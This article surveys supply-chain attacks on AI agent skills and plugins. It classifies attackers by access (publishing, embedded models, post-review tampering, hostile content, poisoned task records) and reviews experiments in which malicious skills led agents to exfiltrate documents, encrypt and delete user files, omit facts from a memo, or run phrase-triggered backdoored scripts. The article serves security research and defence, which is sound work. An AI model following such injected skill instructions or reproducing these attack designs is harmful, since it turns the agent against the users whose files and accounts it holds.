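# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent skills and plugins, classified by the access an attacker needs

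## What are agent skills and plugins, and why do agents obey them?

Agent skills are reusable packages of instructions, often with code or data, that extend what an AI agent can do. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and reading files, often on someone's own computer and with that person's access to files, accounts and networks. Plugins are installable extensions for agents, and many now contain skills. People share both through public catalogues (marketplaces or registries), much as programmers share software libraries. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker exploits this sharing by tampering with something the victim will install or rely on, rather than breaking into the victim's machine.

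These attacks work because of how a skill's text reaches the model and what the agent can do once the model has read it.

### Inside a skill

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains the standard. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the format's security, reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. The comparison is fair because most of a typical skill is prose about how to do a job.

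On disk a skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file in it, SKILL.md, and makes everything else optional: scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, templates and data files. SKILL.md opens with a short header that must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Below the header comes ordinary text in whatever form the author likes. Here is a harmless example, cut down and reworded from the PDF skill in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of the company's developer documentation:

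```
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Pulls text out of PDFs and completes PDF forms. Choose this for any job with a PDF in it.
---

# PDF processing

For plain text, open the file with the pdfplumber library and go page by page.
For a form, read FORMS.md first, then run scripts/fill_form.py.
```

The last two lines are requests in English. They have an effect only because a language model reads them and acts on them.

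### How a skill reaches the model

A model can work only with the text in its context window, which holds the conversation so far plus whatever the product has added. At the top usually sits the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product supplies before the user types anything. Context is limited and costs money, so products load skills in stages, a design that goes by the name of progressive disclosure. With the PDF skill it runs like this:

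1. At startup the product puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. Each takes about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. The user asks for a summary of a PDF. The model compares the request with the descriptions, judges that `pdf-processing` fits, and reads the whole of SKILL.md, usually with an ordinary file-reading command. The standard recommends keeping these instructions under 5,000 tokens.
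3. The agent opens further files only if the task needs them. A summary involves no form, so FORMS.md stays on disk.
4. Had the user wanted a form filled in, the agent would have read FORMS.md and run `fill_form.py`. The source code of the script would not have entered the context, only its output.

In the second step, the model judges which skill to use from the description that each skill's author wrote. It has no list of verified skills to check against.

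The fourth step saves tokens and makes results repeatable, but Li and colleagues point out that the agent sees a script's result without seeing the code that produced it. A script could read files or open network connections and then print an ordinary success message. Agents can miss this in normal use of the format, but they can also read a script before running it, and Anthropic notes that bundled code can serve as documentation. A cautious product or user can therefore reduce the problem.

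Skill text also outlasts the task that called for it. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, the contents of SKILL.md stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. When Claude Code summarises older messages in a long conversation, it then restores the start of each recently used skill, up to a fixed limit. The Agent Skills guide for product makers recommends this kind of protection because an agent that loses its skill instructions partway through gets worse without any visible error. The same protection can keep a malicious skill's instructions in the conversation.

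### Why the agent follows the text

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a skill consists almost entirely of instructions. Products can reinforce this tendency. Gemini CLI, for example, tells its model to prioritize a skill's guidance "within reason", according to Google's *Agent Skills*.

An underlying problem that is harder to fix is that a language model receives instructions and data in the same channel. The skill author's instructions, the text of the user's PDF and the output of a script all arrive as natural language, and the model has to infer from the wording which parts it should act on. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where a well-built query keeps the command separate from the values, so a value that looks like a command is still treated as a value.

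Li and colleagues go further and claim that the standard places an activated skill at "operator level", where its text has the authority of whoever runs the product and outranks the user. The published documents do not fully support this. The specification does not assign skill text a rank. Under the Agent Skills guide, a product can deliver SKILL.md as the result of a tool call, outside the system prompt, and Gemini CLI adds it to the conversation history. Li and colleagues themselves note that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user's request. Obedience to skills therefore looks like a strong tendency that varies with the model and the product, rather than a rule built into the format.

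Prompt injection means placing instructions in the text a model reads so that the model serves the attacker. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive through a channel from which the model is supposed to take instructions, such as a chatbot's message box or, for a skill, SKILL.md and the files it names. In indirect prompt injection, they are in material the agent reads while doing someone else's task, such as a web page, an email or a PDF it is meant to summarise. A defender can try to stop indirect injection by making the model treat that material as data and ignore any commands in it. This approach fails for skills, because a skill is useless if the agent ignores its instructions.

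A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a condition chosen by the attacker is met, so ordinary testing shows nothing wrong. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal under the conditions a study sets. If researchers count only the runs in which the agent had already loaded the malicious skill, the rate will be at least as high as the rate over all runs, and often much higher.

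### What changed between ChatGPT plugins and skills

Skills came after two other widely used ways of extending a language model, both of which put tighter limits on what an extension could do.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. Each plugin described a set of operations on its provider's web server. The model filled in the parameters and the server carried out the operation, so no plugin code ran on the user's machine. Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. Few people built or used plugins, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024.

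The Model Context Protocol (MCP) followed in November 2024. It addressed the need to write separate software for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any compatible agent, with a text description and a fixed set of parameters for each tool. It can run remotely or on the user's computer. Skills then dropped the fixed parameters, which had made complicated procedures hard to express and had excluded authors who could not program.

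The comparison by Li and colleagues covers nine dimensions. The table includes the three that matter most for supply-chain attacks and adds what the model receives.

| | ChatGPT plugins (2023–24) | MCP servers (since November 2024) | Agent skills (since October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Typed operations and a description | Typed tools and their descriptions | Free-form instructions |
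| Review before publication | Mandatory, by software and people | Not required by the protocol | Not required by the standard; depends on the marketplace |
| Where code runs | On the provider's servers | Remotely or on the user's machine | Wherever the agent runs commands |
| Whether declared permissions bind | Yes, to the listed operations | Partly, depending on the client program | No |

Li and colleagues score the old plugins as safe on every property that the plugins' design fixed, including the separation of instructions from data. That score is generous, because the product placed plugin documentation in the conversation as text, and the manifest file reproduced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) had one description for people and another for the model. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection". The real advantage of the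 old design was that a plugin that misled the model still could not run commands on the user's laptop.

Whether anyone has checked a skill depends on where the user got it, and review practices have changed. Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces require no security review. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the published policies of two of them in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They found that skillsmp describes automated scanning at installation, while ClawHub documents no mandatory check before publication. OpenAI's current directory for ChatGPT and Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, publishers must verify their identity, any skills in the package must pass a scan, and the plugin must be reviewed before publication.

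OpenAI again calls the entries in its new directory plugins, but they have little in common with the plugins of 2023. A plugin today is usually a bundle. The Agent Plugins 1.0.0 specification puts skills and MCP server settings into one folder with a small manifest. Vercel proposed the specification and then refined it with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes support for it in GitHub's products. Hooks, commands that run automatically at set moments, are not part of the shared format and stay in product-specific folders. Installing a plugin may therefore add instructions, tools and automatic commands all at once. OpenAI does not accept packages with hooks in its public directory.

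### The consent gap

When people install a skill, they approve a description and perhaps skim SKILL.md. Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent, such as file operations, network connections and running other programs, and *D* as the part of *A* that the skill declares in its description and optional header fields. The user consents to *D*, but the skill's instructions can direct the agent to take any action in *A*. The consent gap is the difference between the two sets.

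For the PDF skill, *D* consists of reading PDFs and filling in forms. On a developer's laptop, *A* may include every file the developer can open and every command they can run. The skill format does not restrict the skill to *D*.

A user's approval of a skill carries over into every later session and covers reversible and irreversible actions alike. It also survives edits, because it applies to the skill rather than to a particular version of its text. Claude Code picks up changes to an installed SKILL.md even while a session is running, so the text a user once read may no longer match the instructions the agent follows.

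Pandey and colleagues distinguish authority from privilege. Installing a skill gives it authority, a standing right to direct the agent, but adds no new privilege, since the agent could already do everything in *A*. If the skill turns the agent against its user, the agent becomes a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers.

The `allowed-tools` header field lets an author pre-approve tools, but unlike a phone app's permission list, it doesn't limit the agent to what is listed. The specification calls the field experimental and describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run". In Claude Code, the agent may use these tools without asking the user, and Anthropic states that every other tool remains callable. Li and colleagues found that another Anthropic product, the Agent SDK, does not read the field at all.

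Few skills declare the tools they use. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 whose headers they could parse, 770, or about one in eight, declared any tools, and 59% of those 770 could do more than they declared. Earlier research on Android apps and browser extensions found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more access than they needed. Android blocks whatever an app has not requested, so developers ask for too much, while a skill works just as well with a tool left off its list. The percentages are rough, because a language model inferred what each skill could do and the sample left out the most and least popular skills.

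The size of this gap depends on the product. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, Gemini CLI asks the user to confirm the source when installing a skill from a remote address, and asks again every time the agent activates a skill. A single approval is therefore not permanent, but the activation prompt shows only the skill's name, its stated purpose and the folder it will open. Claude Code applies its normal permission rules to any tool the skill has not pre-approved. If a skill arrives inside a project folder, its pre-approvals count only once the user has marked that folder as trusted. The specification itself contains no approval procedure, and some products have made up for this better than others. Li and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate in classing the single lasting approval as a property of the specification.

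### What the standard fixes and what the product decides

The standard specifies the folder structure, the two required header fields, the free-form instructions and the staged loading, but it does not require authors to state what a skill needs. The product determines where scripts run, what they can reach, when to ask the user, and whether `allowed-tools` has any effect.

The same skill can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. On the Claude API, Anthropic runs skills in a container where they can't access the network or install more software. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. In the claude.ai app, network access depends on user and administrator settings. A skill written to send files to an attacker would fail on the API but might well succeed in Claude Code, so a measured attack rate is hard to interpret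 without knowing which product and settings the researchers used.

A product may confine a skill to a sandbox, but Li and colleagues observe that neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the confinement is adequate, because the developer never had to state what the skill needs.

### How far a skill resembles a software package

Anthropic advises users to treat a new skill like installing software, and *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the security company SafeDep, likens it to adding a third-party library to a project. Much of the comparison holds. Strangers write skills and publish them in catalogues under names they choose. A skill can depend on other people's code, and its scripts run with whatever access the agent has. Software supply-chain tactics, such as using lookalike names and stealing publisher accounts, work on skills with little change.

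Skills differ from software packages in that they give instructions to an agent. A malicious package has to contain or fetch harmful code, which a scanner can look for. A skill can do harm with prose alone, because the agent supplies the tools and will write any code it needs. A program calls a library at fixed points, whereas an agent picks a skill because its description seems to suit the task, so the author's wording affects how often the skill runs. A given version of a library also does much the same thing on every machine, while the effect of a skill depends on which model reads it and what the user asked, so a reviewer can read every line of a skill and still be unable to list everything an agent might do after reading it.

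## How are attackers classified by the access they need?

Some attackers write the skill themselves. Others wait until after the review and then alter a library that the skill loads, or leave the skill alone and send the victim's agent an email. A reviewer who reads every line of the skill can't find these last two attacks, because they aren't in the skill's own code or text. Researchers describe such differences in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, controls, knows and cannot do. Published threat models for agent skills differ considerably over what the attacker controls.

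### Tiers, powers and phases

Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, sort attackers into three tiers by privilege:

1. A marketplace contributor with no special rights submits new skills, perhaps many near-copies of one skill, and words the descriptions so that agents will pick them.
2. A tamperer can write to the marketplace's storage, or alter a skill on its way to the user, but does not have the author's signing key.
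3. A compromised maintainer or supplier sends out poisoned updates, either with a real publisher's credentials or through a third-party package that the skill depends on.

The signing key distinguishes the tamperer from the compromised maintainer. A publisher signs a skill by using a secret key to attach a code that anyone can verify, and verification fails if even a single byte has changed. This stops a tamperer, but not a thief who has the key or a contributor who properly signs their own malicious skill. In all three tiers, the model's weights, the system prompt and the sandbox stay intact, but the attacker may exploit the model's ordinary weaknesses, such as its tendency to confuse instructions with data.

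Li and colleagues, who surveyed the skill format, describe a single attacker who can publish skills under any identity, change a skill after users have installed it, register package names on public code registries, control the content at a web address that a skill fetches, take over an honest author's account, and inflate download counts. The attacker cannot change the language model or its training data, break cryptography, get into the user's machine except through an installed skill, or force anyone to install one. The assumption that attackers can publish under any identity no longer holds everywhere, since OpenAI now verifies publishers for its plugin directory.

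From there Li and colleagues derive 19 attack scenarios in seven categories: supply-chain compromise (five scenarios), consent abuse (three), code execution (three), data exfiltration (three), prompt injection (two), persistence (two) and spread from one agent to another (one). They place each scenario in one or two of four phases of a skill's life (creation, distribution, deployment and execution). The phases form a loop because a revised skill goes back to distribution while its earlier approvals still stand.

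Another scheme, in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), has four types of attacker: a malicious author, someone who controls a registry, someone who poisons a package further down the chain of dependencies, and an insider with legitimate rights to change the skill. The paper's proofs assume a single attacker who can intercept, replace or drop any skill in transit, forge new skills and alter registry entries, and whose main limit is not having other people's signing keys. This attacker is useful for proofs because a defence that holds against it also holds against every weaker attacker in the model. But few real attackers have all those powers at once, so it is a poor guide to what is likely.

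*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers differently in its study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a large plugin ecosystem. An external content attacker works only through material such as web pages, files and replies from other services. A supply chain attacker spreads malicious plugins, compromises package repositories or manipulates the tools an agent uses. A malicious tenant is an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to reach other users' data.

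### What access shows that phase and harm do not

Li and colleagues' code-execution category includes three scenarios. In the first, the attacker puts a malicious script inside the skill. In the second, a harmless script loads a library without specifying a version, and the attacker later releases a malicious version of that library. In the third, SKILL.md directs the agent to download and run code from an address the attacker controls. The attacker's code runs on the user's machine in all three, but a reviewer checking the skill at installation could find malicious code only in the first. In the second, the reviewer could find at most a missing version number.

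Sorting attacks by phase has a similar limitation. The execution phase covers both a malicious skill that collects passwords and a legitimate skill that fetches a hostile web page. Better vetting of publishers could keep the malicious skill out of the marketplace, but it would not stop the attack through the web page, because the legitimate skill's publisher has done nothing wrong.

Sorting attacks by phase helps a marketplace or product maker decide where to put a check, and sorting by harm helps a company decide what to protect. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test set for malicious-skill detectors, sorts attacks by vector (code, instructions or a mix), by harmful behaviour and by where in the skill the payload sits. Code attacks combine nine behaviours with four placements, instruction attacks fifteen with three, and mixed attacks nine with three, which gives 36 + 45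 + 27 = 108 combinations. This scheme suits scanners because they judge the packages they receive. However, all 108 combinations start from a malicious package, so a scanner with a perfect score might still offer no protection against a hostile email.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, argues that sorting threats by a single dimension can hide the path of an attack, which may enter through one boundary, corrupt something the agent has stored, and do its damage somewhere else. The review records four things for each threat: the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. Its objection is a fair one to classifying attacks by access, since an access class covers only the attacker's starting point. The starting point still has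 to be known early, because it determines which defences can act at all, but the path and the harm need separate descriptions.

### Five classes of access

The five classes below combine the published schemes with the threat models in individual attack papers. No single source uses exactly this set.

1. With publishing access, the attacker can submit a skill of their own but controls nothing on the victim's side. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) gives a clear version: the attacker can write any byte of the skill, but cannot change the host's inputs, its checking code or what its network monitor observes.
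2. Publishing with an embedded model adds a trained machine-learning model that the skill ships and runs. In the threat model of Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BadSkill*, the attacker acts only while developing the skill and cannot alter the agent, the agent's own language model or the machine's permissions.
3. With post-review access, the attacker can change a skill, or something it relies on, after someone has checked or installed it.
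4. With content-only access, the attacker controls nothing but material that the agent reads. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, a different team from the survey's, assume an honest skill from an honest registry and an attacker who can only plant instructions in something like a web page, document or email.
5. With experience access, the attacker can influence the task records from which an agent writes or revises its own skills. An agent that does this is a self-evolving agent, and a record of its steps and results on one task is a trajectory.

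Attacks that use an embedded model could be classed under ordinary publishing access, since the attacker goes through the same marketplace. They get their own class because models have to be inspected differently. Scripts and instructions are readable text, while a model's behaviour is encoded in millions or billions of numbers. Tie and colleagues point out that reading the source code therefore reveals little about a malicious rule the model has learned. Guo and colleagues define a skill as a SKILL.md file plus scripts, which leaves no obvious place for a model.

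The table shows where four published schemes put each class.

| Access class | Badhe and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Bhardwaj | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Marketplace contributor | Several scenarios, such as a malicious script | Malicious author | Supply chain attacker |
| Publishing with an embedded model | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
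| Post-review | Tamperer; compromised maintainer or supplier | Several scenarios, such as account takeover | Compromised registry; poisoned dependency; insider | Supply chain attacker |
| Content-only | Absent | In part, as indirect injection | Absent | External content attacker |
| Experience | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Two of the schemes omit content-only access, and a third covers it only partly. Li and colleagues include a scenario in which a legitimate skill retrieves hostile content, but their list of attacker powers mentions only content at addresses that a skill fetches, so it leaves out the email or receipt that a user hands to the agent. Deng and colleagues cover that case but group every other route under a single supply chain attacker.

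No scheme in the table includes an attacker who works through task records. Their supply chains run from an author through a marketplace to a user, and a skill that an agent writes for itself does not follow that route. Deng and colleagues describe memory poisoning, where an attacker plants a false rule in the agent's long-term memory, but do not give it a separate attacker profile. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) comes closer. It sorts attacks by the channel the attacker controls: the user's request, outside content, memory contaminated in an earlier session, or a compromised skill. But it treats memory and skills as separate channels and does not include an agent that turns one into the other.

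### An expense-report skill

Suppose an employee asks an agent to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report. The agent has a skill for this, which uses a third-party library to convert currencies. Here is what an attacker would need in each class.

| Access class | What the attacker writes | Who must accept it | What inspection of the package at installation could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
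| Publishing | An expense-report skill of their own | The marketplace, if it reviews skills, then the user or agent that chooses one | All of the attacker's text and code, though a reviewer may not foresee what an agent would do with it |
| Publishing with an embedded model | The same, plus a small model that sorts receipts into spending categories | The same | That a model is present and which code calls it, but little about how it behaves on untried receipts |
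| Post-review | A new version of an honest skill, or of its currency library | Whoever controls updates to the skill or library, then the victim's machine when it fetches the new version | No trace of the attack, which does not exist yet; perhaps a library with no fixed version |
| Content-only | A receipt | The employee or mail system that lets it in, then the agent that reads it | Nothing about the receipt; perhaps a flaw in the skill's scripts that a hostile receipt could exploit |
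| Experience | Records of earlier expense reports, or notes attached to them | The system that collects and filters records, then the step that turns them into a skill | Nothing at first, because no package exists; a later look at the generated skill might reveal the bad instruction |

The experience row is the least intuitive because the records the agent learns from need not be false. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the attacker chooses which genuine successes the agent learns from and can add notes to them, but cannot alter what happened, the verification results or the finished skill. The attacker aims to produce a skill that applies a behaviour outside the situations where it was right. For example, an agent that learned only from small, routine claims might write itself a rule to skip a manager's approval, then apply it to large claims. A reviewer would have to know the company's policy to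 see the problem.

### Where the classes overlap

A publisher can also update their own skill after review. The attack then starts with publishing access and ends with post-review access, so Badhe and colleagues assign attacks through updates to both the contributor and the compromised maintainer. A skill can also change after review without the attacker having continuing access. *SkillHarm* (2026) includes skills that complete the user's task on their first run but leave the installed package compromised for later runs. These attacks require only publishing access because the attacker never touches the victim's machine after publication, but a check of the original files might miss the later state.

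External instructions can give an attacker either post-review or content-only access, depending on whether the skill names the source. If the expense-report skill sends the agent to a particular web page for tax rules, whoever controls that page has post-review access, because they can change part of what the skill relies on. If the agent opens a page while looking up a restaurant, the page's owner has content-only access. Li and colleagues classify both as indirect injection. The difference matters because a defender can list and freeze the pages a skill names but can't list every page an agent might open.

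Content-only access can also turn into experience access. *SkillJack* (2026) lists outside content, shared pools of records and compromised datasets as ways for a poisoned record to enter the material an agent learns from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that one route by which agents create skills stores content without inspecting it. In principle, a hostile receipt could affect one expense report and also leave behind a rule that affects later ones.

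A workable rule is to classify each of these attacks by the least control needed to carry it out. If a receipt alone can change the agent's future skills, the attacker needed to control only the receipt, and the lasting effect belongs in the description of the harm.

### Knowledge and severity are separate questions

Attackers with the same access (what they can write) can differ greatly in knowledge (what they can find out). The publisher in *SkillHarm* cannot watch the victim's agent or adapt the attack to it, and does not know the victim's request, files or settings, so the skill has to cause harm in ordinary use. The attacker in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) also supplies skills, but knows the topics of the user's request, the starting files and which other skills are available. This attacker also gets a report on each trial and revises the skills before the next. A high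 success rate under those conditions applies to a well-informed attacker with time to practise.

What attackers know also varies in the other classes. The content-only attacker of Li, Guo and colleagues can't write to the installed skill but can read its published code, and so may study it for flaws. The attacker in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) contributes a limited share of an agent's trajectories and can read its public or installed skills, but can't see the private records or the filters that new records must pass.

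Severity depends mostly on what the product lets the agent reach, so the five classes are not ordered from mild to serious. The same hostile receipt might produce only a wrong total in one product but lead to stolen credentials in another, and a malicious publisher might try to steal those credentials too.

Bhardwaj orders his four attackers by "increasing access and decreasing detectability", but the order is hard to defend. He ranks someone who controls a whole registry below someone who has poisoned one dependency. He also maps all six of his attack types to the malicious author but only three to the insider, whom he ranks highest. The insider may well be the hardest to detect, as Bhardwaj argues, but detectability is separate from access.

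### Why success rates from different classes cannot be ranked

For a published skill to do harm, the marketplace has to admit it, a user has to install it or an agent has to select it, and the agent has to act on it. The overall chance is a product, with each factor conditional on the steps before it:

P(harm) = P(admitted) × P(installed or selected, once admitted) × P(acted on, once installed or selected)

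If a hypothetical marketplace admits half of all malicious submissions, one user in ten installs the skill, and the agent acts on it for 80% of those users, the chance of harm to a given user is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%. A researcher who loads the skill straight into a test agent would report 80%, which is correct for the last step alone.

The 4% is an average of two very different outcomes, because a marketplace decides once, for all users, whether to admit a skill. Among 1,000 users, either the marketplace rejects the skill and nobody is harmed, or it admits the skill and about 80 people are. An attacker can also submit more than once. With two independent submissions, the chance that at least one is admitted rises from 50% to 75%.

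The chance of success depends on different steps in other classes. A hostile receipt, for example, doesn't have to be admitted to a marketplace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent opens the receipt in 20% of cases and acts on it in 30% of those. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. The receipt is more likely to do harm than the attack in the previous example, even though it succeeds less often once the agent has read it. An attack through experience requires more steps. The system must accept the record, turn it into a skill and load that skill for a later task, and the agent must then act on it.

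Researchers often start their tests partway along the attack chain, usually to isolate one step. The tests in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* begin once the malicious packages are available to the agent. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* starts with the compromised skill already present and doesn't test the earlier step of planting a false memory. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) requires the victim to have installed at least two of the attacker's skills. It argues that this happens naturally, since an attacker could offer the skills as a suite under one brand. This argument makes joint installation plausible but doesn't establish how often it would happen.

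Badhe and colleagues found that fake endorsements in a skill's description led the agent to choose the malicious skill in 68 of 149 queries, or 46%. They state that this counts only queries for which the malicious skill had already reached the shortlist of five. If those 149 queries came from the study's full set of 440, as its design suggests, the rate over all queries would be about 15%.

Studies also measure success at different stages of an attack. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* mainly measures whether the system produces a poisoned skill, a step that comes well before harm to a user. *RuntimeTickets* measures whether the harmful effect occurs, and pairs each malicious skill with a benign twin so that a defence cannot succeed by blocking everything. Baek and colleagues found that such differences in metrics limit comparison across the studies they reviewed. Two success rates are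 comparable when they start from the same condition, end at the same outcome and come from the same product, model and settings. For now, most comparable rates come from within a single study.

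## What can an attacker achieve by publishing a skill?

In experiments, malicious skills have led agents to send private documents to outside servers, encrypt a user's files, delete originals the user had asked to keep, and leave a company's cash crisis out of an investment memo. The attacker had no access to the victim's machine. Success rates range from about 2% to 97% in studies of a single malicious skill. Differences between models explain some of this range, but much of it comes from what each study counts as success and how much of the attack it assumes has already worked.

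### The name and description

An agent must find and choose a skill before the skill can do anything, and both steps depend on text the publisher writes. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested the two steps separately on 100 popular skills from ClawHub.

In one test, Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, chose between two versions of the same skill that differed only by one promotional sentence in the description. Over 2,000 trials on each of four models, it picked the promoted version 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the wording had made no difference. Every model showed the bias, but the test was narrow because the agent had only two candidates, both suited the task, and one always belonged to the attacker.

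Marketplaces often rank search results with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how close two texts are in meaning. Saha and colleagues added a short passage to a skill's SKILL.md and ranked the altered skill against the top 20 in its category. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the top three in 56%, compared with about 15% by chance.

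A formula that also rewards downloads, as ClawHub's does, offers some protection. Under one modelled on ClawHub's, altered skills with no downloads won 94% of their comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, once the competing skills had gathered some downloads. An attacker could get round this by inflating download counts, which Li and colleagues assume is possible.

*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested search and selection together. The attacker copies a public skill, rewrites its name and description, and publishes the copy. For each task, a search picks five skills from a repository of roughly 18,000 to 30,000, and the agent chooses one. Across 7,690 tasks from four repositories, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-5.4, chose the attacker's copy 74.2% of the time on average. The copy made the shortlist in 92.8% of cases, so the agents chose it in about 80% of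 those. With four other models, the average was 77.3%.

Agents would have chosen some of these copies even without the rewritten metadata, because every task fell within the copied skill's purpose. Three attacks that other researchers built for different goals got 25% to 30% in the same test, which gives a rough idea of how often agents might choose an ordinary copy. On that basis, the rewritten metadata more than doubled the attacker's share.

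Both studies show that a publisher can get an agent to choose a skill, but neither examined what the agent did afterward. The damage depends on those later actions.

### The instructions

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested agents that already had access to a malicious skill. They built 202 test cases from 23 skills. Each case paired an ordinary task with an otherwise legitimate skill that contained a malicious instruction. They ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent.

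Some of the instructions are ones no agent should ever follow, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. On a single attempt, the share of these that agents carried out ranged from 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). The paper reports 76 such cases in one place and 82 in another, so small differences between models mean little.

Other instructions are harmful only in some contexts. Copying every finished document to an outside server could be a company's backup procedure or a theft. When agents had no policy on whether such instructions were allowed, they followed them in 41% (Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" probably refers to these runs, although the paper treats them as ambiguous. The results for plainly harmful instructions are better evidence of a security failure, because no company policy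 could justify following those instructions.

Schmotz and colleagues also tested a policy that explicitly forbade the action. Averaged over three models, the policy reduced the rate at which agents took the action from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, the rate under the same policy rose to 43.7%, nearly cancelling the policy's benefit. The description may have extra influence because it appears in the system prompt.

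*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 139 cases from the same test set. Without added defences, the agents attempted the malicious action in 12.2% of cases with Nemotron 3 Super, 36.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.5% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original study, which also ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, reported 52% on context-dependent cases. Sonnet 4.5's lower rate in the later study could come from changes to Claude Code, the way the researchers judged each run, or the mix of cases.

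The same paper reports a much higher success rate, 81.4%, on 43 cases that the researchers selected because reworded attacks did well on them. They tested only Sonnet 4.5. The original wording succeeded in 24 of the 43 cases, and at least one of several wordings succeeded in 35. This is good evidence that a fixed test set can make an agent look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show how often reworded attacks succeed in general.

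Fujinuma and colleagues then added a second model that reads each skill and passes a cleaned version to the agent. With Sonnet 4.5, cleaning the skills in advance cut the attack rate from 36.0% to 7.2%, and cleaning them during the session cut it to 12.9%. On the 43 harder cases, cleaning during the session did better, with an attack rate of 18.6% compared with 39.5% for advance cleaning. The other two models completed four to seven percentage points fewer tasks with this protection. The search for new wordings ran against an undefended agent, so an attacker who practised against the second model might do better.

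### Poisoned documentation

An agent may refuse a malicious instruction but still copy malicious material from a skill's documentation into its own work. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, generated 1,070 skills with poisoned documentation and ran them on eight combinations of product and model. They assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill. With Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, explicit malicious instructions never worked, but the agent executed the malicious code from 2.3% of the poisoned skills.

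The abstract gives a range of 11.6% to 33.5%, but this includes runs in which the agent wrote the malicious code without running it. The range is 2.3% to 27.1% if only code that ran is counted.

Technical failures, by contrast, lower some of these figures. The 11.6% is for GPT-5.4 in Codex, where 61% of runs ended in errors that the study counts as failed attacks. Excluding those runs, the rate is 29.7% for code that was written or run, and 9.8% for code that was run. For MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, where 64.5% of runs ended in technical failures, excluding them raises the execution rate from 25.5% to 71.8%. The recalculated rates could still be wrong if some skills were more likely to cause errors.

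The product in which a model ran made a large difference to how many of the malicious skills it executed. GLM-4.7 executed 26 in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own safety training. Sonnet 4.6 executed 25 in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Only five skills went from refused to executed when Sonnet moved to OpenHands, so most of the increase must have come from code that it had written but not run in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues argue from those five skills that the product hardly matters for a well-trained model, but the rise in Sonnet's total executions makes this hard to accept.

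The skills that succeeded also varied by model. In Claude Code, only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models to execute its malicious code. After the researchers reported their findings, the makers of the tested products confirmed four security issues and deployed fixes for two.

### Bundled scripts

Schmotz and colleagues found that moving the malicious content from SKILL.md into a script raised the attack success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% in context-dependent cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% in plainly harmful ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it first.

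In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built backdoored scripts that run hidden code when a user's request contains a phrase the attacker chose. In the main test, an agent used a database of medical records to answer questions. Across nine models, the hidden code ran on 26.7% (Qwen3-VL) to 97.2% (GPT-5.2) of the requests that contained the phrase.

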